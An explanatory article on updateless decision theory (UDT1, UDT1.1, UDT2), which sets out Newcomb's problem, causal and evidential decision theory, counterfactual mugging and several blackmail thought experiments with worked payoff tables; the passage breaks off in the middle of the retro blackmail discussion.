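# Updateless decision theory and games against predictors: UDT1, UDT1.1 and UDT2

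## Newcomb's problem and the ideas the theory builds on

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that Wei Dai proposed in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. It deals with choices in which somebody else's behaviour depends on a forecast of what the agent will do. For example, a lender guesses whether a borrower will repay, and a blackmailer guesses whether a victim will pay. The forecaster, called the predictor, can be a person or a device that reads the agent's code or runs a copy of it. Roughly, Dai proposed that the agent should follow the plan it would have judged best before observing anything, and should think of its choice as the output of an algorithm that the predictor may already have run.

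The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick made it famous.

### Two boxes and a forecast

Martin Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) includes Nozick's own restatement of the puzzle for readers of *Scientific American*. One box holds $1,000, and a second, opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Beforehand, a predictor with an excellent record forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, and left the box empty if it expected the agent to two-box or choose at random. The agent knows all of this.

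| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let p be the probability that the predictor is right, and suppose for now that p is the same whichever choice the agent makes. One-boxing pays the million whenever the predictor was right. Two-boxing pays $1,000 for certain, plus the million whenever the predictor was wrong. The average payoffs are therefore:

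- one box: 1,000,000 × p
- both boxes: 1,000 + 1,000,000 × (1 − p)

The two expected payoffs are equal when 2,000,000 × p = 1,001,000, which gives p = 0.5005. Above that figure one-boxing pays more on average, so the predictor needs to be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. At 99 per cent accuracy, one-boxing is worth $990,000 on average and two-boxing $11,000.

The supposition about p matters because a good overall record doesn't guarantee that one-boxing pays more. According to MathWorld's *Newcomb's Paradox*, one-boxing in general pays more only if the opaque box is more likely to be full for one-boxers than for two-boxers, by a probability margin of more than 0.001. For example, a predictor who expects everyone to one-box is right 90 per cent of the time in a town where nine people in ten do. But the box is always full, so two-boxers get an extra $1,000. The figure of 0.5005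 also assumes that people value money in proportion to its amount, and the cutoff is different for anyone who doesn't.

The difficulty appears when the table is read one column at a time. The predictor has already either put the million in the box or left it out, and nothing the agent does now will change that. If the million is there, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, while taking only that box yields $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both yields $1,000, while taking only that box yields nothing. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in each case. An option that does better than another in every possible state of the world *dominates* it, and the principle that one should never choose a dominated option is among the most plausible principles of choice.

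As Nozick insisted in his reply to readers, two-boxers expect to go home with $1,000 and still think taking both boxes is right, so they are not trying to outwit the predictor. Of the first 148 letters to the magazine, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both; most of the rest rejected the set-up as impossible or proposed cheating. Professional philosophers lean slightly towards taking both. In a 2020 survey reported in the article *Newcomb's problem* on Kris Yotam's wiki, 39.0 per cent chose both boxes and 31.2 per cent chose one.

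### Causal and evidential decision theory

Decision theorists describe the disagreement with the notion of expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A 50 per cent chance of something worth 10, with nothing otherwise, has an expected utility of 5. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes the general formula in a way that shows exactly where the quarrel lies:

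EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) × u(w)

Here a is an act, each w is a way the world might be, u(w) is its utility, and cr(w : a) is a placeholder for "the probability of w if the agent does a". Which act has the highest expected utility can depend on what that "if" means.

In evidential decision theory it means ordinary conditional probability, or how likely w is given the news that the agent does a. In causal decision theory it means something closer to how likely w would be to come about if the agent did a. The two meanings usually give the same answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Studying is a sign that the student will pass and also helps the student pass, so both theories favour it.

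Newcomb's problem pulls the sign and the cause apart. An evidential reasoner notes that one-boxing is excellent evidence of a full box and two-boxing excellent evidence of an empty one. Her calculation is the one with p in it, and she takes one box. A causal reasoner starts from some probability q that the box is already full. Since her act cannot alter its contents, she uses the same q for both options:

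- one box: 1,000,000 × q
- both boxes: 1,000,000 × q + 1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever q is. Robert Stalnaker suggested this way of calculating in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978.

Nozick's best argument for a theory whose followers end up with the smaller prize is a story about a man who does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of a painful hereditary disease, and the gene for it also produces a leaning towards scholarship. The son would rather go to graduate school than play professional baseball, but choosing graduate school would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick calls it "perfectly wild" to conclude that he should therefore play baseball, and it is hard to disagree. The man's parentage was settled before he was born, so avoiding graduate school would only spare him bad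 news.

Ellery Eells defended evidential decision theory in the early 1980s by arguing that someone who knows his own beliefs and desires learns nothing further from his choice, because those beliefs and desires already reflect whatever lies behind it. The son already knows that scholarship attracts him, so he may as well enrol. By the same argument, an evidential reasoner should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. One-boxing is the standard evidential verdict, but some of the theory's defenders reject it.

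One-boxers challenge two-boxers with the question "why ain'cha rich?" Both camps agree that one-boxers tend to leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. Gibbard and Harper replied that if a predictor rewards irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Meacham reasonably finds this reply unsatisfying, because it shows only that causal decision theorists can hold their position without contradicting themselves, which nobody had denied.

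The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a possible compromise. A causal decision theorist can grant that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box ahead of time, since the predictor will notice the disposition and fill the box, while maintaining that the act of one-boxing is still irrational. This requires that the agent can cultivate the disposition before the prediction is made. Meacham considers a predictor who makes the prediction before the agent is born. Nothing she does can cause that prediction, so she has no causal reason to cultivate the disposition, and she again leaves with $1,000.

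### Priors, updating and policies

The agent could instead choose, when the moment comes, the action that the best disposition would have led her to take, without cultivating that disposition beforehand. Stating this precisely requires a few terms.

An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it holds before making an observation. For a fair die, the prior gives each face a probability of one sixth. *Updating* means discarding the possibilities that an observation rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. An agent who hears that the roll was even drops 1, 3 and 5 and gives 2, 4 and 6 a probability of one third each. A *policy* assigns an output to every input the agent might receive. An example is "bet on six if told the roll was even, decline if told it was odd".

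In ordinary decision theory, the agent updates first and then looks for the best act. An updateless agent judges its options with the prior, although its act can still depend on what it hears. For a plain bet on the die this makes no difference, because a bet made on hearing "even" costs and earns nothing when the roll is odd. It can make a difference when a predictor is involved. Suppose that when the roll is odd, a predictor pays the agent a prize if it forecasts that the agent *would have* made a certain bet on hearing "even". Once the agent hears "even" and updates, it ignores the prize, which is paid only on odd rolls. Judged from the prior, the prize still counts, so a slightly bad bet may be worth making in order to win it.

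Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, add a general argument for choosing policies. An updating agent cannot always behave like one that chooses among policies, but an agent that chooses among policies can always behave like one that updates, because "do what an updating agent would do" is one of the available policies.

Meacham's rule makes only two changes to the expected-utility formula: it evaluates complete strategies instead of acts, and it uses the agent's initial probabilities and utilities instead of its current ones. The agent then performs whatever act the highest-scoring strategy specifies for its present situation. It doesn't need willpower or an earlier commitment, which in Meacham's view separates his rule from David Gauthier's older proposal.

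The obvious objection to Meacham's rule is that it is unreasonable to defer to probabilities one has since improved on. Meacham replies that if "reasonable" means "best by current expected utility", the objector has assumed the standard theory in order to defend it. This answers the objection but gives no reason to adopt the rule, and Meacham bases the positive case on what the rule recommends in particular examples. Some of those recommendations are awkward. Under his rule, an alcoholic should go to the bar because "go to the bar and don't drink" is her best strategy, even though she expects to drink once she is there.

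### Source code, simulation and logical uncertainty

The forecast made before the agent's birth still needs explaining. What connects a choice today with a prediction that the choice cannot have caused?

The answer is easiest to see when the agent is a program. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm with access to its own *source code*, the instructions that make up the program. If that code were the single line "if offered the two boxes, take one", anyone who read it could predict the program's choice. With a longer program, the predictor might instead use *simulation*, running a copy to see what it does. For example, on Monday the predictor gives the copy a description of the two boxes, sees the answer "one box", and puts in the million. On Tuesday the original program receives the same description.

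The same code gives the same output for the same input on Monday and on Tuesday, just as two pocket calculators give the same answer to 7 × 8 without exchanging signals. This requires no influence backwards in time. Soares and Fallenstein argue that to ask what would happen if the agent chose differently, one should imagine the decision algorithm giving a different output wherever it is run, not just one machine moving differently. A causal reasoner holds Monday's forecast fixed while varying Tuesday's choice, and so considers a case in which one program gives two different outputs for the same input. The case of the man with the unknown father is different because his parentage does not depend on anyone running his decision procedure.

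It is hard for an agent to imagine its program giving a different output, because the output is a mathematical fact that the agent is still working out. *Logical uncertainty* means not knowing a fact that follows from what one already knows. Newcomb illustrated it with a variant of his problem, which Nozick passes on in Gardner's column. The predictor writes down a term for an integer, and the agent gets the million only if that integer is prime. Someone could read every digit of a very long number without knowing whether it was prime, and no further observation of the world would help. An agent that has its own source code but has not yet decided is in much the same state about its own choice. Ordinary probability theory offers little help here, since it assumes that anyone who knows the premises also knows all the consequences. Dai called the problem open and assumed a "mathematical intuition"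 subroutine that would somehow supply the missing probabilities.

### A short chronology

Nozick learned of Newcomb's puzzle at a cocktail party from the mathematician David Kruskal, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), and published it in 1969. Gauthier argued in 1994 for choosing among whole plans, and Soares and Fallenstein count him among UDT's forerunners. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates the turn towards the newer theories to Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real*. Meacham's draft is dated May 2009. By then Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded LessWrong that year, had an unpublished "timeless decision theory" that people on the forum kept referring to. In August Dai gave up waiting for it and posted his own theory, UDT1, in which the agent picks the best output for the input it has received, judged from the prior. Six days later, in *Ingredients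 of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2009) summarised his version as choosing as though one controlled the logical output of the computation one carries out. He followed it with a full paper in 2010. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky's theory stayed closer to causal thinking about consequences, and Dai's to evidential thinking. In February 2010 Dai revised UDT1 into UDT1.1, in which the agent picks a whole policy and then applies it to the input. In January 2011 he sent a private mailing list a sketch of UDT2, in which the agent picks a program to turn into and when to do so. He made the sketch public only in 2019, in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, remarking that he was "not very happy with it currently".

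## How UDT1 turns an input into an action

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai describes an agent as a program with source code S. Its input X is a string of bits containing all of its memories and sensory data, and its output Y is a string that represents its decision. Dai asks what would follow if S, given X, returned Y rather than some other string Z. Even an agent that can read its own code can't find the right Y by running S and copying the answer. That would be circular, because the question is what S should be.

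### What an output changes

The simplest effects of S's output are on other programs. Suppose a program P contains a line that calls S with input X and uses the result. If S returns Y, then every line that calls S with X, in P or any other program, receives Y. One can then trace how the rest of P runs. Dai calls these effects the *computational consequences* of Y. An agent that cared only about how certain programs ran could get what it wanted just by choosing what to return.

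A program can also depend on S without containing it. For example, P′ might call a subroutine S′ that another programmer wrote from scratch but that always gives the same output as S for the same input. If S returns Y, then S′ also returns Y, so the choice affects P′ too. Dai calls this wider class of effects *logical consequences*. S′ might also match S only partly, by returning just the first bit of S's output or by agreeing with S on only some inputs. A predictor that works out S's answer without running S line by line depends on S in this looser sense.

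Dai treats the physical universe as one more program, with S running somewhere inside it. The agent's preferences about the universe then become preferences about how that world program runs. An agent that doesn't know which program describes its universe has a list of candidates, P1, P2, P3 and so on. Each has an execution history, a full record of its run, which Dai writes as E1 for P1, E2 for P2 and so on. The utility function U takes all of these histories together and returns a single number.

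That last step is more general than most purposes require. If the agent's preferences about one world don't depend on what happens in another, U is a weighted sum of separate utilities, one for each world. Dai treats the weights as a probability distribution over the programs, which stays the same whatever the agent observes.

### The rule

On receiving X, the algorithm goes through every output it could return. For each candidate Y it estimates how likely each combination of histories would be if S returned Y on this input. It multiplies the utility of each combination by that probability, adds up the results, and returns the candidate with the highest total:

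Y* = the Y that maximises Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩)

One reader of the post asked how the choice of Y could make any difference, since both P_Y and U are functions of the histories alone. It matters because each candidate output Y has its own probability distribution P_Y, while U stays the same. McAllister's short formal note, *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, makes the notation clearer by replacing P_Y with a function M(X, Y, E), the probability that the programs would have the histories E if the algorithm returned Y on input X. For any fixed X and Y, the values of M over all possible E add up to 1. M is the mathematical intuition module, the subroutine that Dai assumed without saying how to build it.

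The formula therefore represents two kinds of uncertainty. M represents logical uncertainty, which here means the agent's uncertainty about how a given program runs once S's output is fixed, even though that is a mathematical fact. The weights inside U represent uncertainty about which world is real, including how a coin landed.

### Counterfactual mugging

Dai's first test case was a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov had posted on the same forum a few months earlier, in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. The agent learns of the arrangement only after the coin has landed heads, so it cannot commit beforehand, and it will never meet Omega again. Nesov's Omega asks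 for the money on tails, but this account follows Dai's program, which swaps the labels.

The agent starts with $100, and there are two worlds to consider:

- In the heads world, the program calls S with the input "heads". If S returns "give $100", the balance falls by 100.
- In the tails world, the program calls a prediction routine, which forecasts what S returns on the input "heads". If the forecast is "give $100", the balance rises by 10,000.

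Suppose the agent values money in proportion to its amount and gives each world a weight of one half. The last column gives the utility of each of the four combinations of output and forecast.

| S returns on "heads" | Forecast | Balance in heads world | Balance in tails world | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | Give | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Give $100 | Refuse | $0 | $100 | $50 |
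| Refuse | Give | $100 | $10,100 | $5,100 |
| Refuse | Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

If the forecast is always right, only the top and bottom rows can happen. Paying is worth $5,050 and refusing $100, so UDT1 pays. The difference of $4,950 equals Nesov's figure for the expected gain before the toss.

An agent that updates on the same input, "heads", stops considering the tails world, compares paying nothing with paying $100, and keeps its money. UDT1 has no step that discards the tails world. Its output on "heads" also affects that world through the forecast. This effect is a computational consequence if the prediction routine runs a copy of S, and a logical consequence if the routine only analyses the code.

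The forecast doesn't have to be perfect. Let a be the probability that Omega forecasts payment if S pays, and b the probability that it forecasts payment if S refuses. These are the numbers that M has to supply. Averaging over the rows of the table gives:

- paying: 5,050 × a + 50 × (1 − a) = 50 + 5,000 × a
- refusing: 5,100 × b + 100 × (1 − b) = 100 + 5,000 × b

Paying is better when 5,000 × (a − b) is more than 50, so it has to raise the chance of a "pay" forecast by more than one percentage point. If a is 60 per cent and b is 50 per cent, Omega is a poor predictor, but paying still yields $3,050 on average, compared with $2,600 for refusing. If Omega forecasts payment from everybody, a and b are both 1, so UDT1 refuses and ends up $50 better off on average than if it paid.

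Many people find it absurd to give up $100 after the coin has landed, when paying can gain them nothing. One of Nesov's readers suggested imagining the other outcome, in which Omega appears and says it would have handed over $10,000, but it simulated asking for $100 and saw a refusal. Anyone hearing this would wish they were the kind of agent that pays. Another reader replied that the toss had in fact gone against the agent, and paying could not reverse it. Both readers are right about the facts, but they disagree about whether the agent should judge its choice from before the toss or after it. UDT1 is defined to evaluate the choice from before the toss, without an argument for doing so. Dai credited Nesov with the idea of solving the puzzle by not updating.

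The same structure appears in games with no superhuman predictor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes one in which Alice draws a card that is either High or Low, with equal chances, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows a Low card, p drops to zero and she loses nothing that round. But if she always shows Low cards, Bob can tell that a hidden card is High, and she loses a dollar on every High card, or 50 cents per round on average. If she never shows a card, p stays at one half and she loses 25 cents every round. Hiding a Low card costs her 25 cents in that round but reduces her loss in rounds where the card is High, just as paying Omega on heads earns money on tails.

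### An urn without updating

Dai's next example shows how an agent that never updates can still learn. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones, and a program draws them out one at a time without putting them back. Before each draw, it calls S with the list of colours drawn so far, and S returns a probability that the next ball is red. After the draw, the program adds to S's score log₂ of the probability that S gave to the colour that came up. A prediction of 0.5 always scores −1, a confident correct prediction scores close to 0, and a confident wrong one scores far below −1.

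The ten balls can come out in 3,628,800 orders. Each order is a separate world, and all the worlds have the same weight. Suppose the first ball is red, so S receives a list with the single entry "red". What should S return?

Call the answer q. In half of the worlds the first ball is white, and S never receives this input. As long as nothing else in those worlds depends on its answer, they contribute the same amount to the total whatever q is. That leaves 1,814,400 worlds that begin with red. The second ball is red in 806,400 of them and white in 1,008,000. The part of the total that depends on q is therefore proportional to

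806,400 × log₂(q) + 1,008,000 × log₂(1 − q)

This is largest when q = 806,400 / 1,814,400 = 4/9. Four of the nine remaining balls are red, so an ordinary Bayesian would also predict 4/9 after updating. UDT1 gives this answer without setting any world's probability to zero or rescaling the rest. Rescaling would have multiplied the expression by a constant, which doesn't change which q maximizes it.

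In the sample run that Dai printed, the balls come out red, red, white, white, red, red, red, white, white, white. The predictions are 1/2, 4/9, 3/8, 3/7, 1/2, 2/5, 1/4, and then 0 for the last three, when only white balls are left. The final score is about −7.98. Any other order would give the same score, because this way of predicting assigns a probability of 1/252 to each of the 252 possible colour sequences. Always answering 0.5 would have scored −10.

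Dai mentions a cruder method that gives nearly the same predictions. S could generate a great many random functions from colour lists to predictions, compute each one's average score, and follow the best one. That amounts to choosing a whole policy, which is how he later fixed the theory in UDT1.1.

Never updating makes no difference in the urn problem, just as it made none in the plain bet on a die. It does make a difference in the mugging, because what happens on tails depends on what S would have said on heads. In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, a short summary of the theory, forum member AlephNeil (2010) calls predictors like the one in the mugging "telepathic robots", meaning machines that respond to the player's strategy before the player has carried it out.

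### The missing mathematical intuition

The decision to pay Omega depended on a and b, which both came from a module that doesn't exist. Dai acknowledged in the discussion under his post that the proposal had "huge gaps". He also wasn't sure that maximising expected utility was the right response to logical uncertainty, and called that part of the rule a temporary placeholder.

S is deterministic, so it returns only one output for a given input, but M must predict what would happen for each possible output. Soares and Fallenstein explain why ordinary conditional probability doesn't help much. A sufficiently accurate description of the agent gives probability zero to any action it won't take, and probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are undefined. Adding a little randomness avoids the zeros but creates a different problem. Suppose an agent almost always takes a bad action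 and takes the best one only when cosmic rays hit its circuits. Conditional on taking the best action, it has probably suffered damage, and it would give up a good deal to have itself reset. The agent would then be judging the action by the accident that led to it rather than by what the action would achieve. M therefore has to provide logical counterfactuals, which describe what would follow from outputs that S may never return. Neither Dai nor McAllister explains how M would do this.

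Partial substitutes came later. In one, the agent searches for proofs about what each output would lead to. Another is the algorithm in *Logical Induction* (2016), which assigns mathematical statements probabilities that no efficient betting strategy can exploit. The paper describes the result as theoretically interesting but impractical, and notes that the algorithm does not make decisions.

### Which worlds go on the list

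Someone also has to write the world programs. Dai wrote them by hand for the mugging, and he did much of the analysis by putting a forecast of S inside the tails world. A commenter on *Towards a New Decision Theory* asked how an agent that met Omega in real life would know to model it that way. If turning the situation into a program is hard, whoever writes it may be solving most of the problem for the agent.

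Even when the agent has the programs, finding S inside them is difficult. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves in some specified way, such as always giving the same output as S. The agent would have to rely on methods that are sometimes wrong, so it would depend more on M.

UDT's recommendation in the *smoking lesion* problem depends on how the problem is modelled. A lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Drawn as a tree of possible events, the problem looks much like Newcomb's, with the lesion in place of the predictor. According to AlephNeil, UDT nevertheless recommends smoking, because it treats S as code that the agent is free to write and so discards the supposed link between the lesion and the choice. One reader objected that reframing the case to get the correct answer seemed like cheating. The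 objection is fair in one respect, because the formula doesn't yield a recommendation until somebody decides whether the lesion depends on S. In AlephNeil's favour, the lesion doesn't depend on anyone running S, just as parentage doesn't in Nozick's related story about a man who doesn't know which of two men is his father.

The list also has to be complete from the start. *Embedded Agency* observes that this kind of reasoning works when the prior already contains every possibility. Dai suggested including everything. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that all structures that exist mathematically also exist physically, and Dai thought a general decision theory should allow for this by default. The agent would then have preferences about all of mathematics, or at least about the parts that depend on its decisions and that it can reason about. Dai acknowledged that this would require a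 full solution to logical uncertainty and a way to translate vague human wishes into exact preferences about mathematical objects.

### What the weights mean

In the mugging, each world had a weight of one half because the coin was fair. The user supplies these weights. In *Another attempt to explain UDT*, the forum member cousin_it (2010) says that the theory can run on any prior, and that toy problems use small priors made for the purpose.

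Different weights can change whether the agent should pay. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented a rival to Omega called No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. A policy of paying gains $4,950 on average in the worlds with Omega and forgoes $10,000 in the worlds with No-mega. Paying is therefore better only if No-mega's worlds have less than about half the weight of Omega's. An updateless agent can't dismiss No-mega on the grounds that Omega is the one who turned up, so it will pay only if it gave No-mega a low enough weight to begin with.

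A standard proposal for setting the weights is the Solomonoff prior, which treats each possible world as a computer program and gives shorter programs more weight. But a program's length depends on which universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, it is written for. David Matolcsi's *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026) gives the example of a friend who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room. On a contrived machine with Bigfoot built into its language, a world with Bigfoot in the next room is a very short program, so it gets a large weight. The choice of machine would stop mattering with unlimited evidence, but nobody has that.

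Dai (2009), in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, went through four things that the weights might measure:

- how likely each world is to be the only real one;
- how likely the agent is to be in each world, if all of them are real;
- how real each world is, if reality comes in degrees;
- how much the agent cares about each world, if all of them are real.

He found something arbitrary in all four. Any particular prior contains some information, such as which universal machine its author picked, even though a prior is supposed to represent total ignorance. He leaned towards the option based on caring, because people are allowed to have arbitrary values but not arbitrary beliefs.

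This reading suits UDT1 well. If a weight measures how much the agent cares about a world, an observation gives no reason to change it, whereas it would be strange not to revise a belief about which world is real after seeing evidence. Hearing "heads" tells the agent which input it is responding to and where its output has effects, but it doesn't make the tails world matter less. Dai's *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012) includes the question of how to make decisions if all possible worlds exist. The reading fits this question too, because there would then be no single real world to have beliefs about.

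A reader of *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* objected that this allows wishful thinking, because if no fact settles which weights are right, people could choose to care only about worlds in which everything turns out well. Dai replied that people already care about the other worlds and want those to go well too, which is the same reason they don't rewrite their utility functions to give everything infinite utility. He also asked whether the reader, given proof that all possible worlds are real, would put all his money into lottery tickets because he cared only about the worlds where they win. If the reader would carry on much as before, he already gives more weight to simple, orderly worlds. The reader agreed that this was a good point, but said that in his experience wishing for things had not made them happen, and that he took this as evidence about the world he was in.

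In his reply, Dai explains why most people's weights are sensible, but he doesn't show that someone with peculiar weights has made a mistake. This is why treating probabilities as purely subjective bothers Matolcsi. He thinks the friend who expects Bigfoot is wrong in some important sense and doesn't merely have different tastes. If the weights measure how much the friend cares about each world, we can say only that he cares a great deal about worlds with Bigfoot next door.

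## What UDT does when a reliable predictor is involved

UDT1 works best when the predictor can work out what S returns on a given input, by running S or studying its code, and the agent can't do the same to the predictor. An agent that can out-compute its predictor runs into different problems.

### Newcomb's problem as a program

With a perfect predictor, Newcomb's problem is a short world program that calls S twice:

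1. On Monday, call S with a description of the two boxes. If it returns "one box", put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. Otherwise leave that box empty.
2. On Tuesday, call S with the same description, and pay out whatever is in the box or boxes it chooses.

UDT1 tries each output in turn. If S returns "one box", both lines receive that answer and the program pays $1,000,000. If S returns "both boxes", the program pays $1,000. The other two payoffs in Newcomb's table, $1,001,000 and nothing, would require S to return different outputs for the same input. UDT1 therefore compares only $1,000,000 with $1,000, and takes one box.

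Two-boxers will object that taking both boxes dominates. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) reply in *Functional Decision Theory* that dominance depends on what one holds fixed. Switching from one box to two gains $1,000 if the contents of the box stay fixed, but loses $999,000 if the match between forecast and choice stays fixed. An appeal to dominance therefore can't settle the dispute, because each side has already decided what to hold fixed.

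Functional decision theory (FDT) tells an agent to choose the output of its decision function instead of a physical act. Dai's theory is one of its acknowledged forerunners. Most published criticism of this family of ideas targets FDT, so each objection has to be checked separately against UDT1.

One objection concerns the first call to S, which produces the forecast. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues that one-boxing must be right if the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure. But the philosopher Will MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, points out that a predictor needn't run or represent anybody's algorithm. She might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. FDT would treat this as a mere statistical link and take both boxes. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting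 people are like this, and that FDT would therefore two-box in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which was supposed to motivate it.

The point also applies to UDT1 if, according to its mathematical intuition module, the forecast would have been the same whatever S returned. I don't think this is much of a problem, since an English agent who takes one box will probably find it empty.

 It does count against the theory for anyone who wanted one-boxing to come out right however the predictor makes her forecasts.

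MacAskill also argues that there is no sharp line between a predictor and an ordinary cause such as the smoking lesion. If the lesion gradually became more like an agent making forecasts, FDT's advice would have to flip at some arbitrary point. UDT1 can answer this in principle, because its module can assign degrees of dependence. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is better if it raises the probability of a full box by more than a tenth of a percentage point. The advice still flips, but at the point where the two options have equal expected value, which isn't arbitrary.

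### Two transparent boxes

In Gary Drescher's version of the problem, both boxes are transparent. One contains $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the other only if she forecasts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 behind. The agent then sees that both boxes are full.

The predictor has to work out what S returns on the input "full". Suppose she is right 99 per cent of the time, and that the agent takes the $1,000 whenever the large box is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares work through the case for FDT, and UDT1 makes the same comparison:

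| S returns on "full" | Forecast right (99%) | Forecast wrong (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | Box full, gets $1,000,000 | Box empty, gets $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both | Box empty, gets $1,000 | Box full, gets $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

UDT1 leaves the $1,000 even though it can see the million. It takes the $1,000 on the input "empty", because the predictor's forecast doesn't depend on its output for that input.

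Causal and evidential reasoners who see that the box is full take both boxes, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. An evidential reasoner would take only the one box if it were opaque, but once she can see inside, her choice is no longer evidence about its contents. Yudkowsky and Soares note that she would pay for a blindfold, because a predictor who expects her to look will leave the box empty.

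Most people think it absurd to leave $1,000 in plain sight, but many of them give the opposite answer to a puzzle of Derek Parfit's. A driver who is very good at detecting lies finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert. He will take her to the city only if he believes that she will pay him $1,000 on arrival. Once she is in the city, paying gains her nothing, yet many people think she should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two puzzles have the same structure, with the rescue in place of the million. They suspect that the sight of the money sways people in the first case and gratitude to the driver in the second. This is an equally good reason to distrust both intuitions.

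### Counterfactual blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein describe an AI agent that has grown rich on the stock market. An honest researcher obtains its source code and can predict its actions perfectly. He has also written a virus that will crash the market a day after its release, costing him and the agent at least $150 million each. The agent can stop the virus only by sending him $100 million. The researcher is cautious, so he releases the virus only if he is sure the agent will pay.

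The researcher therefore works out what S returns on the input "the virus is out, send $100 million". If S returns "pay", he releases the virus and the agent loses $100 million. If S returns "refuse", he never releases it and the agent loses nothing, so UDT1 refuses. An agent that updates on the message compares losing $100 million with losing $150 million, and pays. The researcher foresees this, so he sends the message.

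The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Let e be the probability that a blackmailer threatens an agent who would refuse, and suppose he always threatens one who would pay. The average losses are:

- paying: the sum demanded
- refusing: e × the damage threatened

Refusing is better when e is less than the demand divided by the damage. In the researcher's case, the cutoff is two thirds. Yudkowsky and Soares have a similar case in which the blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens $1,000,000 of damage, so the cutoff is 0.1 per cent. If the blackmailer wrongly threatens 0.09 per cent of refusers, refusing costs $900 on average, and FDT refuses even after receiving the letter. If he threatens everybody regardless of what they would do, e is 1 and the agent should pay. UDT1 therefore has no general rule against giving in to threats, but refuses when refusing makes the threat unlikely enough.

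### Evidential blackmail

The next case catches evidential reasoners but not causal ones. There is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost the same agent $150 million. The researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and forecasts whether the agent would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message. He sends the message only if exactly one of two things is true:

- there is no scandal, and the agent would pay;
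- there is a scandal, and the agent would refuse.

The sender explains all this in the message and asks for the money. Yudkowsky and Soares use termites instead of the scandal in their version, which they call *XOR blackmail* after the logical term "exclusive or".

An evidential reasoner who receives the message notes that if she pays, there is no scandal and she loses $100 million. If she refuses, there is a scandal and she loses $150 million. So she pays. UDT1 keeps both worlds in view, with their original weights. The payoffs are in millions of dollars:

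| S returns on the message | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Message comes, −100 | No message, −150 | −100.2 |
| Refuse | No message, 0 | Message comes, −150 | −0.6 |

The scandal costs $0.6 million on average under either policy. The agent's choice affects only the circumstances in which the message arrives. If its policy is to pay, the message arrives in almost every world where there is no scandal.

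Ellery Eells's defense of evidential decision theory, which appeals to self-knowledge, fails here because, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, the evidential reasoner pays even if she knows herself perfectly. Paying is good news because of the researcher's rule for sending the message, not because of some hidden inclination of hers.

A causal reasoner also refuses to pay, since paying can't undo a scandal. But he believes that if he had paid, the message would still have come and the scandal would still have been real, which would mean that a perfect predictor had made a mistake. An updateless agent believes that if it had paid, the message would not have come. Both refuse in this case, but the difference between their reasons matters in the next one.

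### Retro blackmail

A causal reasoner that expects counterfactual blackmail can rewrite itself into an agent that refuses, as long as it does so before the researcher obtains its code. The researcher then reads the new code and does not blackmail it.

Soares and Fallenstein designed *retro blackmail* so that this remedy fails. The researcher already has the agent's original source code, and the agent knows this. The agent can still rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, and the researcher allows for this in his forecast. It would be best for the agent to rewrite itself so that it refuses, because the researcher could deduce from the original code that it would make this change.

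The causal reasoner doesn't. He regards the copy that the researcher is studying as a separate thing, which his own decision can't affect, and he considers two possibilities:

- The copy rewrites itself to refuse. Then the researcher won't release the virus, whatever the real agent does.
- The copy leaves itself alone. Then the virus is coming, and it will be better to be free to pay $100 million than to be bound to lose $150 million.

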